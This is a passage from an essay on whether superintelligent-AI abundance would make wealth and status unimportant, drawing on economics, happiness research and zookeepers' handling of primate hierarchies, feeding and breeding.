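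Oddly, splitting land ownership evenly can increase inequality. If Ann owns 90% of the land but only 10% of the leftover energy, and Ben has the reverse, each uses half the land. If land ownership is then split evenly, Ann's use falls to 30% and Ben's rises to 70%. Song finds the same effect in a simulated economy of 200 people. In practice, people with a lot of land usually have a lot of other things too, in which case splitting the land reduces inequality.

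Owning the data centres may or may not bring lasting wealth, depending on how much computing people want. If they want a fixed amount and better software lets each chip do more, chips stop being scarce and their owners lose the income that scarcity brought. In Song's simulation, that income falls from 64 to almost zero. If people still want more computing than the chips can deliver, the income lasts, and in the simulation it rises from about 446 to 607. The simulated economies are invented, so only the direction of each change matters.

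The model also assumes competition. A monopolist could keep charging high prices for something that costs almost nothing to make, and chip owners could hold political power even if their chips earned them little.

Wages are probably the omission that matters most for the argument about plenty. Song leaves them in the background and gives everyone some of the basic resource to begin with. Someone who lost their job to a robot and owned no land, energy or shares would have nothing to trade for even very cheap bread. Korinek proposes giving displaced workers a small part of the extra output. This could leave everyone better off than before, but he warns that it may be hard to achieve politically.

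### Dividing up the Sun

Suppose machines eventually captured all the Sun's output, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. An equal split among 8.3 billion people would give each person about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ watts, over 2,000 times what all of humanity uses today.

Now suppose one person takes everything except a millionth, and the others share that millionth equally. Each of them gets

3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1,000,000 ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁰ watts

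Everyone else gets 46 gigawatts each, about the output of 46 large nuclear reactors and nearly 20 million times what the average person uses now. The one greedy person has about 8 quadrillion times as much as anybody else. Extreme inequality is therefore compatible with plenty of energy for all, though other goods, such as coastline, would still be limited.

But people couldn't use their 46 gigawatts on Earth. If everyone tried, Balbi and Lingam's full formula, taken at face value, gives a surface temperature of about 1,900°C, hot enough to melt iron. Nearly all of the energy would have to power machines in space, and people on Earth would depend on whoever controlled those machines to send something back.

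The greedy person also has to leave the millionth alone. It's a tiny sacrifice, but Yudkowsky's point about Bernard Arnault's $77 applies here too.

### Sixteen doublings

Rudolf Laine, who has written about how AI could entrench existing wealth, made a similar estimate in dollars. He calculated that American billionaires' wealth would have to double about 16 times before giving away 1% of it could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth.

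The estimate holds up with current figures. UBS (2026) puts the world's billionaire wealth at a record $19.7 trillion, with about 44% of it, or roughly $8.7 trillion, in the United States. One percent of the American share is $87 billion, or a little over $10 per person. To provide $500,000 each, the wealth would have to grow about 48,000-fold. Fifteen doublings would give everyone about $342,000, and sixteen would give them $684,000. *America's Billionaires Hold More Wealth Than the Bottom 57% of U.S. Households* (Grieve and Hardy) cites lower counts of American billionaire wealth, $8.4 trillion from Forbes and $6.7 trillion from the research firm Altrata, but both would also require sixteen doublings.

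The wait depends on how fast billionaires' wealth grows. The table uses the growth rates from Korinek and Binder, assuming that this wealth keeps pace with output, and two recent growth rates for billionaire wealth from UBS.

| Growth of billionaire wealth | One doubling | Sixteen doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year (business as usual) | 35 years | 560 years |
| 9% a year (average since 2017) | 8 years | 125 years |
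| 18% a year (full automation, slower forecast) | 4 years | 67 years |
| 25% a year (growth in 2026) | 3 years | 50 years |
| 100% a year (full automation, faster forecast) | 1 year | 16 years |

The estimate assumes that a dollar still buys as much of what people need, as Laine specifies, and that there are still 8.3 billion people. The assumption about prices matters most. If land prices rose as fast as billionaires' wealth, then after sixteen doublings each person's $684,000 would buy only as much land as $10 buys today, though it might still buy a vast amount of clothing, medicine and robot labour. The estimate is therefore much more reliable for goods that machines can make than for a house in a popular city.

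More generosity would shorten the wait. If the billionaires gave away everything instead of 1%, nine doublings would be enough. If they did so today, everyone would get about $1,040.

### What people would be given

Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is only about four doublings, which he thinks would be possible within a decade or so of full automation.

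But an economy growing at top speed mostly makes machinery, materials and energy, because anything people consume can't be used for growth. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months, and so would the flow of goods to people. Yet he expects the companies and countries that control the machines to reinvest most of what they make to keep up with each other.

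Fast growth alone doesn't guarantee that people survive. A small share of a huge output can be generous, but people have to live until output is that large. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people consume 80 of them. Its owners then cut people's share to 1% and put the rest into growth, and output doubles every year. In the first year people get 1 unit, and most of them starve. After seven years the same 1% is 128 units, more than people consumed before the cut.

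Shulman is hopeful that some country would let companies build the factories. If the United States refused, he expects a place like the United Arab Emirates to welcome them and grow a hundred times richer. That is a good reason to expect the output to exist somewhere, but it doesn't give people in other countries a claim on it.

Even now, being able to make enough of something doesn't mean that everyone gets it. Korinek points to life-saving treatments that cost almost nothing to produce but that many people can't afford, because patents let the owners charge high prices. Robots could lower the production cost further, but the owners could still charge the same price.

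## Whether plenty makes wealth and status unimportant

Step three of the argument is that if people survive and everyone gets plenty of whatever machines can make, wealth, job and office will stop mattering. That is plausible for some benefits of being rich, such as not worrying about the rent, but it can't be true of being the richest person in the village.

### Two kinds of need

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) divided human needs into absolute and relative ones. People feel absolute needs whatever the situation of those around them. Someone with a toothache, for example, wants a dentist even if everybody else has a toothache too. People feel relative needs only if meeting those needs makes them superior to others. Keynes thought that abundance could satisfy absolute needs, perhaps quite soon, but that relative needs might be insatiable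 because they rise with the general standard of living.

Keynes predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, and that accumulating wealth would lose its social importance. People would come to see the love of money for its own sake as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". Some would still chase wealth blindly, but the rest would no longer have to applaud them. In his view, society rewards the wish to be superior because greed helps to build up capital. He expected abundance to remove that reason, but not the wish itself.

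Rich countries have roughly reached the living standards Keynes predicted, but not the fifteen-hour working week. One explanation is that people keep working to keep up with each other. A Columbia University text with the same title as his essay, *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (2019), objects that this can't fully explain it, because people also spend more and more on things like health care. Health care is hard to call a relative need, since a patient would want a new cancer drug even if nobody else had cancer.

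Absolute needs may be harder to satisfy than Keynes thought, because inventors keep finding new ways to meet them. Abundance could still satisfy them if everyone got each new drug when it appeared. But if the rich got it ten years before everyone else, wealth would matter a great deal to anyone who was ill during those ten years.

### Goods that growth can't multiply

*The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of the economist Fred Hirsch's 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, argues that economic growth can never satisfy people's wish for positional goods such as distinction, exclusive access or leadership.

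Suppose ten families live on a hill and each wants the highest house. Robots could make every house ten times bigger and put a tower on each, but only one family can have the highest. A family can move up the ranking only if another moves down, so the average rank stays at 5.5 however much the robots build.

Claassen (2009) explains that Hirsch's positional goods are of two kinds. People want some goods, such as luxury watches, because owning something scarce sets them apart. Other goods, such as quiet beaches, get worse as more people use them. Machines might reduce crowding by building more coastline or better virtual beaches. They can't do much to satisfy the demand for luxury watches, because a watch no longer distinguishes its owner once everybody has one.

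Hirsch also thought that growth makes the competition worse. As people get richer, more of them can afford to compete for positional goods, which then take up a larger part of the economy. If so, superintelligence would make status matter more than ever. But *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, finds no reason in principle to expect more status-seeking in richer societies, because status can also become more expensive. When everyone can afford a big wedding, for example, a couple needs an enormous one to stand out, and many might not try.

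Hirsch may have counted too many things as positional. *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016), a review, points out that only 500 people can run Fortune 500 companies, but that the total number of companies isn't fixed, so good jobs are positional only at the very top. Front seats at the opera, an example in the encyclopedia entry *positional economy*, are similar. Robots could build a thousand more opera houses, each with its own front row, but front seats for any one performance would still be limited. A world with more leisure could also have more choirs and chess clubs, so more people could be the best singer or player in their group, although this wouldn't help those who want to be the best in the world.

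### What people would lose their advantage in

Most of the distinctions people care about today combine absolute and relative advantages.

| Distinction | What it gives its holder now | Would plenty remove the advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Comfort, security, first pick of scarce things | Mostly, except the first pick |
| Occupation | Income, respect, something to do | The income, yes |
| Political office | Power over laws and budgets | No |
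| Fame | Other people's attention | No |
| Citizenship | A place to live, public services, often a vote | Only if plenty crosses borders |
| Beauty | Attention, a wider choice of partners | Perhaps some of it |

Step three is most convincing for wealth. If everyone has a good home, a doctor and a staff of robots, a billionaire's money buys little extra comfort, but the billionaire can still outbid everyone else for land and original paintings. Money might also start to buy things it can't buy now, such as tripled intelligence or doubled energy. If AI made such changes possible but expensive, differences in wealth would create differences in ability and matter more than they do today.

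If machines did all the surgery, surgeons would become more equal to other people by losing their jobs and high incomes, along with the respect and sense of purpose their work gave them. Keynes worried about people losing their work. He thought the idle rich of his day had mostly failed to find a good use for their time, and that most people would need some work to be content, though three hours a day would be enough.

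Political office is a different kind of advantage, because its main benefit is power rather than something the holder consumes. A minister in a country where nobody is hungry still decides what is legal. If people live on payments from the state instead of wages, whoever sets the payments has more power over them than a minister has now. The office might become ceremonial if an AI made all the decisions, but that would result from the AI's rule rather than from abundance.

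Fame depends on attention, which doesn't increase just because machines make more goods. If everyone has time to follow 150 people, the average person has 150 followers, whether the world contains a thousand people or a trillion. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, an essay about people who fear missing their last chance to get rich, Scott Alexander suggests that vast numbers of future historians will study the few people who lived when superintelligence arrived. If 8.3 trillion historians each followed 150 of the 8.3 billion people alive now, the average person today would have 150,000 followers. Alexander's example is Saint Veronica, who by tradition gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face. Her name is still in use, while the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year has been forgotten. Such attention would make people alive today more famous, but it wouldn't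 help anyone born later, and some people would still be much more famous than others.

Citizenship might become more valuable, because a country that grew very rich might share the proceeds only among its own citizens. It would also have less reason to let foreigners in, since their work would no longer add to its output. Growth alone wouldn't fix this, but sharing the proceeds across borders would fix most of it.

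Beauty is harder to judge, because plenty could make everyone better-looking. David Hemenway, a health economist at Harvard, told Harvard Magazine that it isn't clear people would be happier if cosmetic surgery did this, since they seem to want to look better than others. The magazine compares this competition to an accelerating treadmill on which nobody gets ahead. If people could choose any face, looks might stop distinguishing them, but they would still compete for partners, presumably on some other basis.

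### How much people mind being behind

Hemenway and Sara Solnick tried to measure the wish to be ahead in a 1998 survey of 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. They asked people to choose between earning $50,000 while others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the first option, giving up half their income to earn more than others.

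The answers depended on the good in question. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods in the survey and vacation time was the least. In a 2005 follow-up, health and safety were among the least positional. However, these were choices between imaginary worlds.

Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, looked at how people said they felt in their actual neighbourhoods. The data came from interviews with 8,944 Americans in couples between 1987 and 1994, who rated their happiness from 1 to 7. Luttmer compared the ratings with earnings in each person's local area, which had about 150,000 inhabitants on average. In the simplest version, the result was

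happiness = 0.20 × ln(own household income) − 0.20 × ln(average local income) + a constant

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by about 0.69 each time income doubles. Doubling a household's income therefore goes with a rise in happiness of about 0.14 points, and doubling the average income around it goes with an equal fall. If everyone's income doubled, the two effects would cancel out. The formula implies the same for hundredfold growth, though it would be rash to apply it to growth that large.

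A more careful estimate put the effect of a household's own income somewhat above that of its neighbours' income, which suggests that general growth does make people a little happier. But the difference was small enough to be chance. Luttmer also checked whether rich neighbours mattered only because they made housing more expensive, and found no difference between renters and owners. The effect of neighbours' income was stronger among people who socialised with their neighbours, and it came almost entirely from neighbours with the same level of education.

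An experiment in California comes closer to isolating the effect of the comparison itself. In 2008 the Sacramento Bee newspaper put the salaries of the state's public employees on a searchable website. Card, Mas and colleagues (2012), in *Inequality at Work*, emailed a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses about the site. A few days later they surveyed all employees at the three campuses and analysed 6,411 responses. The email raised the share of employees who had used the site from about 19% to almost 50%.

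Although nobody's pay had changed, people who earned less than the median for their department and type of job were less satisfied if they got the email, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The share who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. Both effects were probably larger for people who looked up the salaries, since many ignored the email. People who earned more than the median were no more satisfied if they got the email. Rank within the department seemed to matter more than the size of the pay gap, and the lowest-paid quarter reacted most.

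Other evidence, some of which Card and colleagues mention, points the other way. Stevenson and Wolfers (2008) found that absolute income matters more than relative income, and Kuhn and colleagues (2011) found that people aren't less happy when their neighbours win the lottery. Perhaps people mind a colleague's higher salary because it looks like a judgment about who is worth more, whereas a lottery prize is only luck. If so, unequal wealth in a world without jobs might cause less resentment than unequal salaries do now, at least if people saw it as luck.

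### Would people with plenty still mind?

Everyone in these studies lived in a world where money still bought important things. A low salary can mean a worse school for one's children, or that an employer doesn't value one's work. Plenty might remove the first worry, and the end of employment would remove the second. So we can't learn from these studies how much people would care about rank if it had no practical consequences.

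They do suggest that people who have enough to eat still mind how they compare with others. The university employees, for example, earned about $67,000 on average. In the 2005 follow-up to the Harvard survey, income had no significant effect on how positional people's answers were. Studies also find harm from other people's income more consistently in rich Western countries than in poor ones, the opposite of what one would expect if the concern faded as people got richer.

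Frank (2005) offers an evolutionary explanation for why people care about their relative position. Early human societies often had famines, but even in the worst famines there was some food, and it went to those who had more than others. People who cared about their relative position tried harder to improve it, so they were more likely to survive. If this is right, abundance would remove the original reason for caring about rank, but people might still care about it, just as they still crave sugar when the shops are full of it. The explanation is plausible, but evolutionary explanations of this sort are hard to test.

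People also seem to compare themselves mostly with others like them. The Californians looked up colleagues in their own department, and Luttmer's respondents minded neighbours with the same education. A meta-analysis in *Nature* concluded that economic inequality isn't generally associated with worse well-being or mental health. So someone who owned a moon might care very little that a trillionaire had a galaxy, but be annoyed if a neighbour had a better moon.

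### Wants that keep growing

In a reply to Laine's essay on AI and wealth, a commenter sets positional wants aside and divides the rest into satiable and scalable ones. A moderate amount of resources nearly satisfies satiable wants, such as those for food, comfort and a pleasant home. Scalable wants would be satisfied about twice as well with twice the resources. For example, someone who wants there to be as many happy lives as possible could always use another planet.

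Suppose Ann wants a comfortable life and Ben wants to create happy lives. Each expects a million times the resources of a rich person today but gets half that. Ann hardly notices, but Ben can create only half as many lives. On this view, getting a small share of a huge total is a serious loss only for people like Ben. Even Ben may not need to own much if the people who own the resources share his aims, which is more likely if those aims are generous.

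Another commenter doubts that ordinary selfish wants are so easily satisfied. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending. If a person who spends $1 a day has a satisfaction of zero, then

- $1,000 a day gives ln(1,000), or about 7
- 10³⁰ dollars a day, a guess at what a galaxy's owner might spend, gives about 69

Every doubling adds another 0.69, so the owner of a galaxy would gain as much from a second galaxy as a person on $1,000 a day would gain from another $1,000 a day. Galaxy owners might then compete for more galaxies as hard as people compete for money today.

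For comfort as people know it now, satisfaction probably levels off faster than the logarithm of a person's resources. A logarithm would make every doubling count equally, but most people would agree that going from $10,000 to $20,000 a year does more for someone than going from $1 billion to $2 billion. New inventions, however, give people new things to want. Nobody could have bought a smartphone in 1990 at any price, and a galaxy's owner may have access to pleasures that nobody has thought of yet. Someone with a small share could be much better off than anyone alive today and still miss out on a lot.

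Lifespan is hard to place in the division because wanting to stay alive seems like an ordinary selfish want but becomes scalable over a long enough time. Staying alive takes energy every year, so if energy limits a person's lifespan, someone with twice as much energy can live twice as long.

### A slightly smaller moon

Alexander wrote *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* for well-off people in Silicon Valley who worry that they will join a "permanent underclass" unless they get very rich before superintelligence arrives. He thinks a few oligarchs probably won't end up owning everything, and that his readers would be fine even if they did. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander says the worst case is owning a moon, made fit to live on, in one of Amodei's galaxies. He thinks it would be a waste to spend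 the most important years in history making business software to get a moon 20% bigger than everyone else's.

Our Moon has a surface of about 38 million square kilometres. If the neighbour's moon had 20% more surface, the difference would be about the size of Australia, but the poorer neighbour would already have nearly five times that area.

Some readers took the moons more literally than Alexander intended, and he restated the argument in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market today becomes $2.5 million. People with no savings could stay as well off as they are now if charity and government redistributed 1% of the total. If the economy grows a millionfold, 0.0001% would be enough. Since the United States redistributes about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, he expects the world to redistribute that much. He admits that people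 whose jobs disappear early may have a very bad time before the growth arrives.

One objection is that this argument relies on the rich remaining generous to strangers. Superintelligence could change people's attitudes a great deal, and nobody knows whether that generosity would survive. It is also unclear how the rich might hold on to the other 99% of their wealth, or what they might do with the power it gave them. Alexander himself counts oligarchy among the serious dangers, but he thinks it threatens freedom and democracy more than it threatens his readers' standard of living.

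He also concedes that a permanently richer neighbour "might grate for some people". Evidence from neighbourhoods and universities supports this, and suggests the harm would be real but fairly small for most people. Permanence might make it worse, since someone near the bottom today can at least hope to move up. Alexander replies that wealth is only one kind of status. Dolly Parton and Jeff Bezos are admired for different reasons, and someone with an ordinary moon might sing much better than the neighbours. This should help most people find something to be proud of, but it doesn't help those who specifically mind being poorer.

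If twenty people end up with 99% of the universe and use it in ways that do little for anyone else, one critic objects, for reasons other than envy, that this would be a colossal waste even if everyone else lived in comfort. The rest of civilisation would be only 1% as big as it could have been. Its members would also run out of energy much sooner, so they might live for 100 billion years instead of 10 trillion. The critic compares this to rich people sending soldiers to take all the timber and leaving the poor to freeze in winter. The loss of energy feels different from the loss of timber only because both lifespans sound like forever.

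The complaint about numbers will persuade only those who think that creating more happy people is good in itself. The complaint about lifespan is harder to dismiss, because a person who has enjoyed 100 billion years will probably still not want to die at the end of them, and owning a moon would not change that. Alexander's argument shows that a small share could provide a wonderful life by today's standards, but the twenty owners would still be taking something that other people could use.

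## How zookeepers handle rank and food

Zookeepers choose carefully where to put food, because a high-ranking animal can eat far more than its share of a meal that would have fed the whole group. Animals also fight over things that keepers can't supply in bulk. In the zoo comparison, by contrast, rank stops mattering once the keeper brings enough food for every animal.

### One pile or fifty

The ten apes in the example needed twenty kilos of food a day and got sixty. Few zoo apes are fed that much. *Developing and validating a holistic welfare assessment tool for zoo-housed great apes* (Neufuss, Pullen and colleagues, 2026) notes that zoos commonly manage chimpanzees' access to food to prevent obesity. A real keeper is more likely to bring roughly twenty kilos, which is enough for all ten apes only if none takes more than it needs.

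Suppose the keeper tips the twenty kilos out in one heap. The dominant male eats four kilos, and the next three apes eat three kilos each. That leaves seven kilos for the other six, or about 1.2 kilos each, although the keeper brought exactly enough for all ten. If the heap was a mixture of grapes and cabbage, the first four probably took the grapes and left the cabbage.

Now suppose she makes fifty piles of 400 grams and spreads them around the enclosure. The male can still have any pile he wants, but he can't guard the other forty-nine while he eats it. By the time he has eaten his two kilos, or five piles, the other nine apes have had a chance at the remaining forty-five, which come to two kilos each. They may not split them evenly, since the second-ranked ape can still chase off the third, but it's much harder for any ape to take a double helping.

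Researchers studying wild capuchin monkeys used this effect to vary how much food the top-ranking, or alpha, male could control. In *Male resource defense mating system in primates?*, they put out twelve bananas, either all on one platform or split among three platforms at least 250 metres apart. Earlier work at the site had shown that an alpha male could effectively keep a platform to himself.

Keepers traditionally feed captive primates once or twice a day, giving them all their monkey chow at once and often in one place (Beisner and Isbell, 2011). Pruetz and Isbell (2000) list studies in which animals, including rabbits, baboons, capuchins and several kinds of macaque, became more aggressive as their food became more concentrated. Providing more food can even increase fighting. *Pre-feeding agonism and seasonality in captive groups of chimpanzees* describes how field researchers once put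 out food to get wild chimpanzees used to them, and had to manage the feeding carefully to prevent extra aggression.

Spreading a meal over time doesn't make feeding much fairer if the food always lands in the same spot. In *Floor Feeding Sows Their Daily Allocation over Multiple Drops per Day*, researchers watched pregnant sows on a farm where the daily ration fell from overhead hoppers in several drops. The later drops were no fairer than the first. Dominant sows spent the most time right under the hoppers, where most of the feed fell, while submissive sows stood more often on the slatted part of the pen, apparently staying away from food they wanted.

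### What keepers do about it

The survey by Neufuss and colleagues covered seven zoos in Britain and Ireland, each with one group of 3 to 21 chimpanzees. All seven scattered food every day and took dominance into account when distributing both favourite foods and the rest of the diet. Most also put food high up in the enclosure or hid it in vegetation. AAP (2019), a Dutch organisation that rescues exotic animals, tells chimpanzee keepers to offer food and water in several places so that low-ranking animals can get to them.

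Some keepers split the group for meals. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Produce the Same Types of 'Laugh Faces'* describes the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia, where colonies of 11 to 50 chimpanzees live in large outdoor enclosures. Around noon, most of them come indoors for about two hours, and families and subgroups eat in separate spaces, which in effect suspends the hierarchy during the meal. They spend the other 22 hours together.

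Keepers can also train the dominant animal. Bloomsmith, Laule and colleagues (1994), in *Using training to moderate chimpanzee aggression during feeding*, used food rewards to teach a dominant male to sit still while the others received and ate their share. Aggression, threatening displays and submissive behaviour all fell during meals, but the group showed no general fall in conflict at other times. The male had learned that sitting still at mealtimes brought him food, but he had not learned to treat the others as equals.

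Scattering food also has measurable effects, though they are less clear-cut than the example of the fifty piles implies. In *Chopped and dispersed food enhances foraging and reduces stress-related behaviours*, Waasdorp, Tuffnell and colleagues (2021) studied a group of nine white-naped mangabeys, a West African monkey, at Rotterdam Zoo. The monkeys got their vegetables either whole or in five-centimetre pieces, and either in one patch two metres square or spread over five areas. The researchers tried each of the four combinations once and watched for 18 hours each time, recording every monkey except the infant.

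When the food was both chopped and scattered, the four low-ranking monkeys spent significantly more time foraging than the four high-ranking ones. Total aggression didn't change. But the monkeys stole more from each other when scattered food was chopped than when it was whole, perhaps because a victim with other pieces left didn't much mind.

This is encouraging for low-ranking monkeys but hardly conclusive. A monkey might forage for longer because it is finding less food. All four low-ranking monkeys were also juveniles, so their age might explain the difference. The monkeys scratched, sucked and bit themselves most when the food was whole and spread out, and these behaviours are possible signs of stress. Waasdorp and colleagues suggest that high-ranking monkeys were stressed by having valuable food around that they couldn't monopolise.

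Mathy and Isbell (2001), in *The relative importance of size of food and interfood distance*, offered a captive group of rhesus macaques two pieces of apple at once in 254 trials. They separately varied the size of the pieces, from 1 to 40 grams, and the distance between them, from 1 to 5 metres. Size affected aggression more than distance did, but Waasdorp and colleagues explain that distance better predicted whether one monkey could monopolise the food. Keepers could therefore reduce fights by cutting the apples up and make shares fairer by spreading the pieces out. According to Chancellor and Isbell (2008), food that takes longer to eat causes more fights because it is worth more and there is more time to fight over it.

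Spreading food out also reduced conflict in other experiments. Boccia, Laudenslager and Reite (1988), in *Food distribution, dominance, and aggressive behaviours in bonnet macaques*, report fewer hostile encounters when food was spread through the enclosure than when it was all in one place. *Food distribution, but not market forces, predict behavioral social tolerance in rhesus macaques* (2025) describes a large outdoor group that ate from central feeding places, then from scattered ones. The monkeys tolerated each other more when the food was scattered, though the size of the effect depended on their rank.

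### Monkey Hill

Sharing out food better would not have been enough to save the baboons that London Zoo put on Monkey Hill, an artificial rock enclosure that opened in 1925 and measured 100 feet by 60 feet. Russell and Russell (1968), in *Violence, Monkeys and Man*, call the colony an affluent society because the keepers regularly supplied plenty of food for all. They draw on a 1932 book by the anatomist Solly Zuckerman, who studied the colony closely.

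The food was plentiful, but the baboons didn't share it. When someone threw in a bunch of bananas, the most dominant baboon crammed his cheek pouches full and kept the rest at his feet. A small baboon dropped what it was eating when a stronger one came near.

The deaths had more to do with sex than with food. Russell and Russell attribute 8 of 61 male deaths and 30 of 33 female deaths to violence. Fifteen of the females died in little more than a month. Many of the males died of disease, though some of those also had severe wounds. Ratch (2024), in *Pineal/Perineal*, gives totals of 62 males and 32 females but the same numbers of violent deaths, and describes males killing females in fights over sex. Only one of fifteen babies born on the hill by the early 1930s survived.

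The zoo's own choices largely explain this. It had ordered only males, partly because it thought visitors would like their larger size and showier fangs and buttocks. Six of the 97 baboons that arrived were female, for reasons nobody knows. The animals were strangers to each other, and Ratch estimates that they had about a hundredth of their usual space.

Hamadryas baboons were a particularly bad species to do this to. In the wild, they live in large groups made up of families, each with one adult male and one or more females. Times Higher Education's *Marriage and monkey business* (1996), a review of a book by the zoologist Hans Kummer, compares the lasting pair-bonds in these families to marriage. Monkey Hill had 91 males and 6 females, so at least 85 of the males couldn't have a family.

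In 1927, according to Priceonomics, the zoo added 30 females and five adolescent males, hoping to calm the group, but violence broke out again. In 1930 the superintendent removed the surviving females, after which both violence and attendance fell.

It's impossible to say exactly how much of the killing came from the shortage of females, from crowding or from mixing strangers. The calm after 1930 suggests that competition for females mattered a lot, although so many baboons had died by then that the hill was also less crowded. It seems clear that this violence isn't normal for the species. Kummer, who watched wild hamadryas baboons, told Russell and Russell that their fights never caused serious wounds. Feeding the baboons prevented none of the killing. The zoo's owners cared what the public wanted to see, and their choice of exhibits probably caused most of the killing.

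### The night cage at Arnhem

Such trouble can occur even in a well-run zoo. Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands gave its chimpanzees an island of nearly a hectare for most of the year and a heated hall for the winter. Four adult males, nine adult females and at least ten young lived there. The males hardly ever injured each other badly, but in September 1980 two of them apparently killed a third.

The primatologist Frans de Waal had been watching the chimpanzees for years. De Waal (1986) explains in *The Brutal Elimination of a Rival Among Captive Male Chimpanzees* that the males were competing for rank and matings. A chimpanzee acknowledges another's higher rank by lowering its body and making a series of soft grunts, so observers could tell which male ranked highest.

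Yeroen, the oldest male, was the alpha in 1976. Luit overthrew him with the help of the younger Nikkie. About a year later Yeroen teamed up with Nikkie and helped him become the alpha. Luit was at least as strong as either of them, but he couldn't beat both together.

De Waal thinks of this as a deal in which Nikkie got the top rank and Yeroen got back the group's respect and a good share of the matings. In Nikkie's first year on top, Yeroen mated nearly twice as often as either Nikkie or Luit. Both overtook him in the second year because Nikkie had stopped helping him keep Luit away from the females.

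On 4 July 1980, Luit climbed towards a fertile female, and Yeroen screamed and held out a hand to Nikkie for help. Nikkie walked off, and Yeroen jumped on him from behind and bit him in the back. Two nights later there was a serious fight in the males' night cage. Nikkie and Yeroen had badly bitten fingers and toes, while Luit had one scratch. With the alliance broken, Luit was suddenly the alpha male, apparently without having to win a fight for it.

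The keepers took the three males out of the group for a week and put them together only under supervision. After that the males rejoined the group by day and slept apart, but keeping them apart at night became harder. Neither Luit nor Yeroen would accept being left out if the other two got into a cage together, and the keeper sometimes worked until late in the evening to separate them. After about seven weeks, the staff decided to let the males sleep together if they strongly wanted to. De Waal believed at the time that chimpanzees were better judges of their own relationships than humans were.

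On the night of 12 September, Luit suffered deep wounds all over his body and lost several toes and both testicles. The zoo's vet operated for three and a half hours, but Luit died that evening. Nobody saw the fight. Since Nikkie was unhurt and Yeroen had only superficial cuts, de Waal concludes that the two worked together. Their alliance soon recovered, and Nikkie became the alpha male again and did most of the mating.

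Crowding doesn't explain the attack very well. The males had slept in the same cages for nearly 800 nights without a fight, and they didn't have to share a cage. Captivity did make the attack easier, because a wild male in Luit's position might have kept away from the others for a while. But wild chimpanzees kill each other too. In 1968, Russell and Russell still described them as extremely peaceful after thousands of hours of observation, but by 1986 de Waal could cite several reports of lethal violence.

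More food would have made no difference at Arnhem. Only one male can hold the top rank, and a mating that goes to one male doesn't go to his rival, so the keepers couldn't divide either the way they could divide food. The top rank may not even have been worth having, since Luit had only one of the 19 matings that observers recorded in the group during his ten weeks as alpha male.

The keepers took no side between the males, and for seven weeks they put a lot of work into separating them. After they stopped, they still took no side, but the outcome depended on which two males joined forces.

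### Why keepers leave a hierarchy alone

Keepers often have good reasons not to break up a hierarchy. Some captive breeding colonies of rhesus macaques contain several families under a clear female hierarchy. Johnston, Meeker and Ramsey explain in *Utility of automated feeding data to detect social instability* that when the group becomes unstable, fighting within or between these families can cause injuries and deaths. Staff therefore watch for changes in rank and alliances to try to catch trouble before serious fighting starts. A key animal's loss of appetite can be an early warning, so feeding records help staff prevent fights as well as check who is eating.

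On Monkey Hill, highly dominant baboons broke up quarrels among their juniors, though often indiscriminately. When one of them died of disease, the hierarchy could collapse and fighting could break out across the colony. A keeper who removed the worst bully might therefore have caused more fighting.

Other keepers stay out of it because they think animals should settle these matters themselves. Female baboons at Toronto Zoo fought over who would lead, and Chatelaine quotes a staff member as saying, "They have to sort it out." After months of conflict and some injuries, the two main rivals reached what the zoo called an "uncomfortable truce".

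A keeper may not care which male comes out on top, but once one has, replacing him could mean weeks of fighting. A keeper who mainly wants a quiet enclosure therefore has a reason to keep him there, even if she likes him no better than the rest. An AI that cared a great deal about avoiding unrest could protect today's billionaires and presidents in the same way, which is a problem for the claim that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to favour them. It would have protected a different set of people just as readily, but that wouldn't help everyone else.

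Monkeys' behavior doesn't show how people would behave under such an AI, though people also care about rank when they have enough to eat. But the problem of the single heap doesn't depend on the species. If an AI delivered all of a country's goods to one ministry, whoever ran the ministry could take a double share or make others wait. Delivering the goods to each household would make that much harder, just as fifty piles are harder for a monkey to guard than one. Even then, somebody would have to protect the deliveries, as the impartial keeper protected the bowls.

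An AI could therefore make people's shares of food and other divisible goods fairly equal if it wanted to and kept working at it. It would have a harder time sharing out the presidency, because there is only one and it can't be scattered like food. The AI could rotate the office, take away its powers or abolish it, but each would change the hierarchy itself, which zookeepers are often reluctant to do.

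## How zoos control numbers and breeding

The reassuring version of the zoo comparison leaves out population control. Even a zookeeper with unlimited food has to decide how many animals to keep, because well-fed animals breed and their enclosure has limited space. Zoos choose which animals breed, send some elsewhere and occasionally kill healthy ones.

### Why zoos fill up

Good care causes much of the shortage of space in zoos. Meireles, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues (2026), in *Aging populations threaten conservation goals of zoos*, examined the records of 774 mammal populations in European and North American zoos from 1970 to 2023. Most zoo animals now probably outlive their wild relatives, so healthy old animals occupy the places that newborns need. Few zoos have room to expand, so many have cut births by giving animals hormonal contraceptives, castrating them or keeping the sexes apart.

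Zoo populations are getting older as a result. The share of mature females that were breeding was falling in 49% of the North American populations and 68% of the European ones. Some populations had disappeared from their region's zoos (14% in North America and 3% in Europe). A population with few young animals can't easily recover from an epidemic or a run of failed pregnancies, and a female that goes years without breeding may no longer be able to breed.

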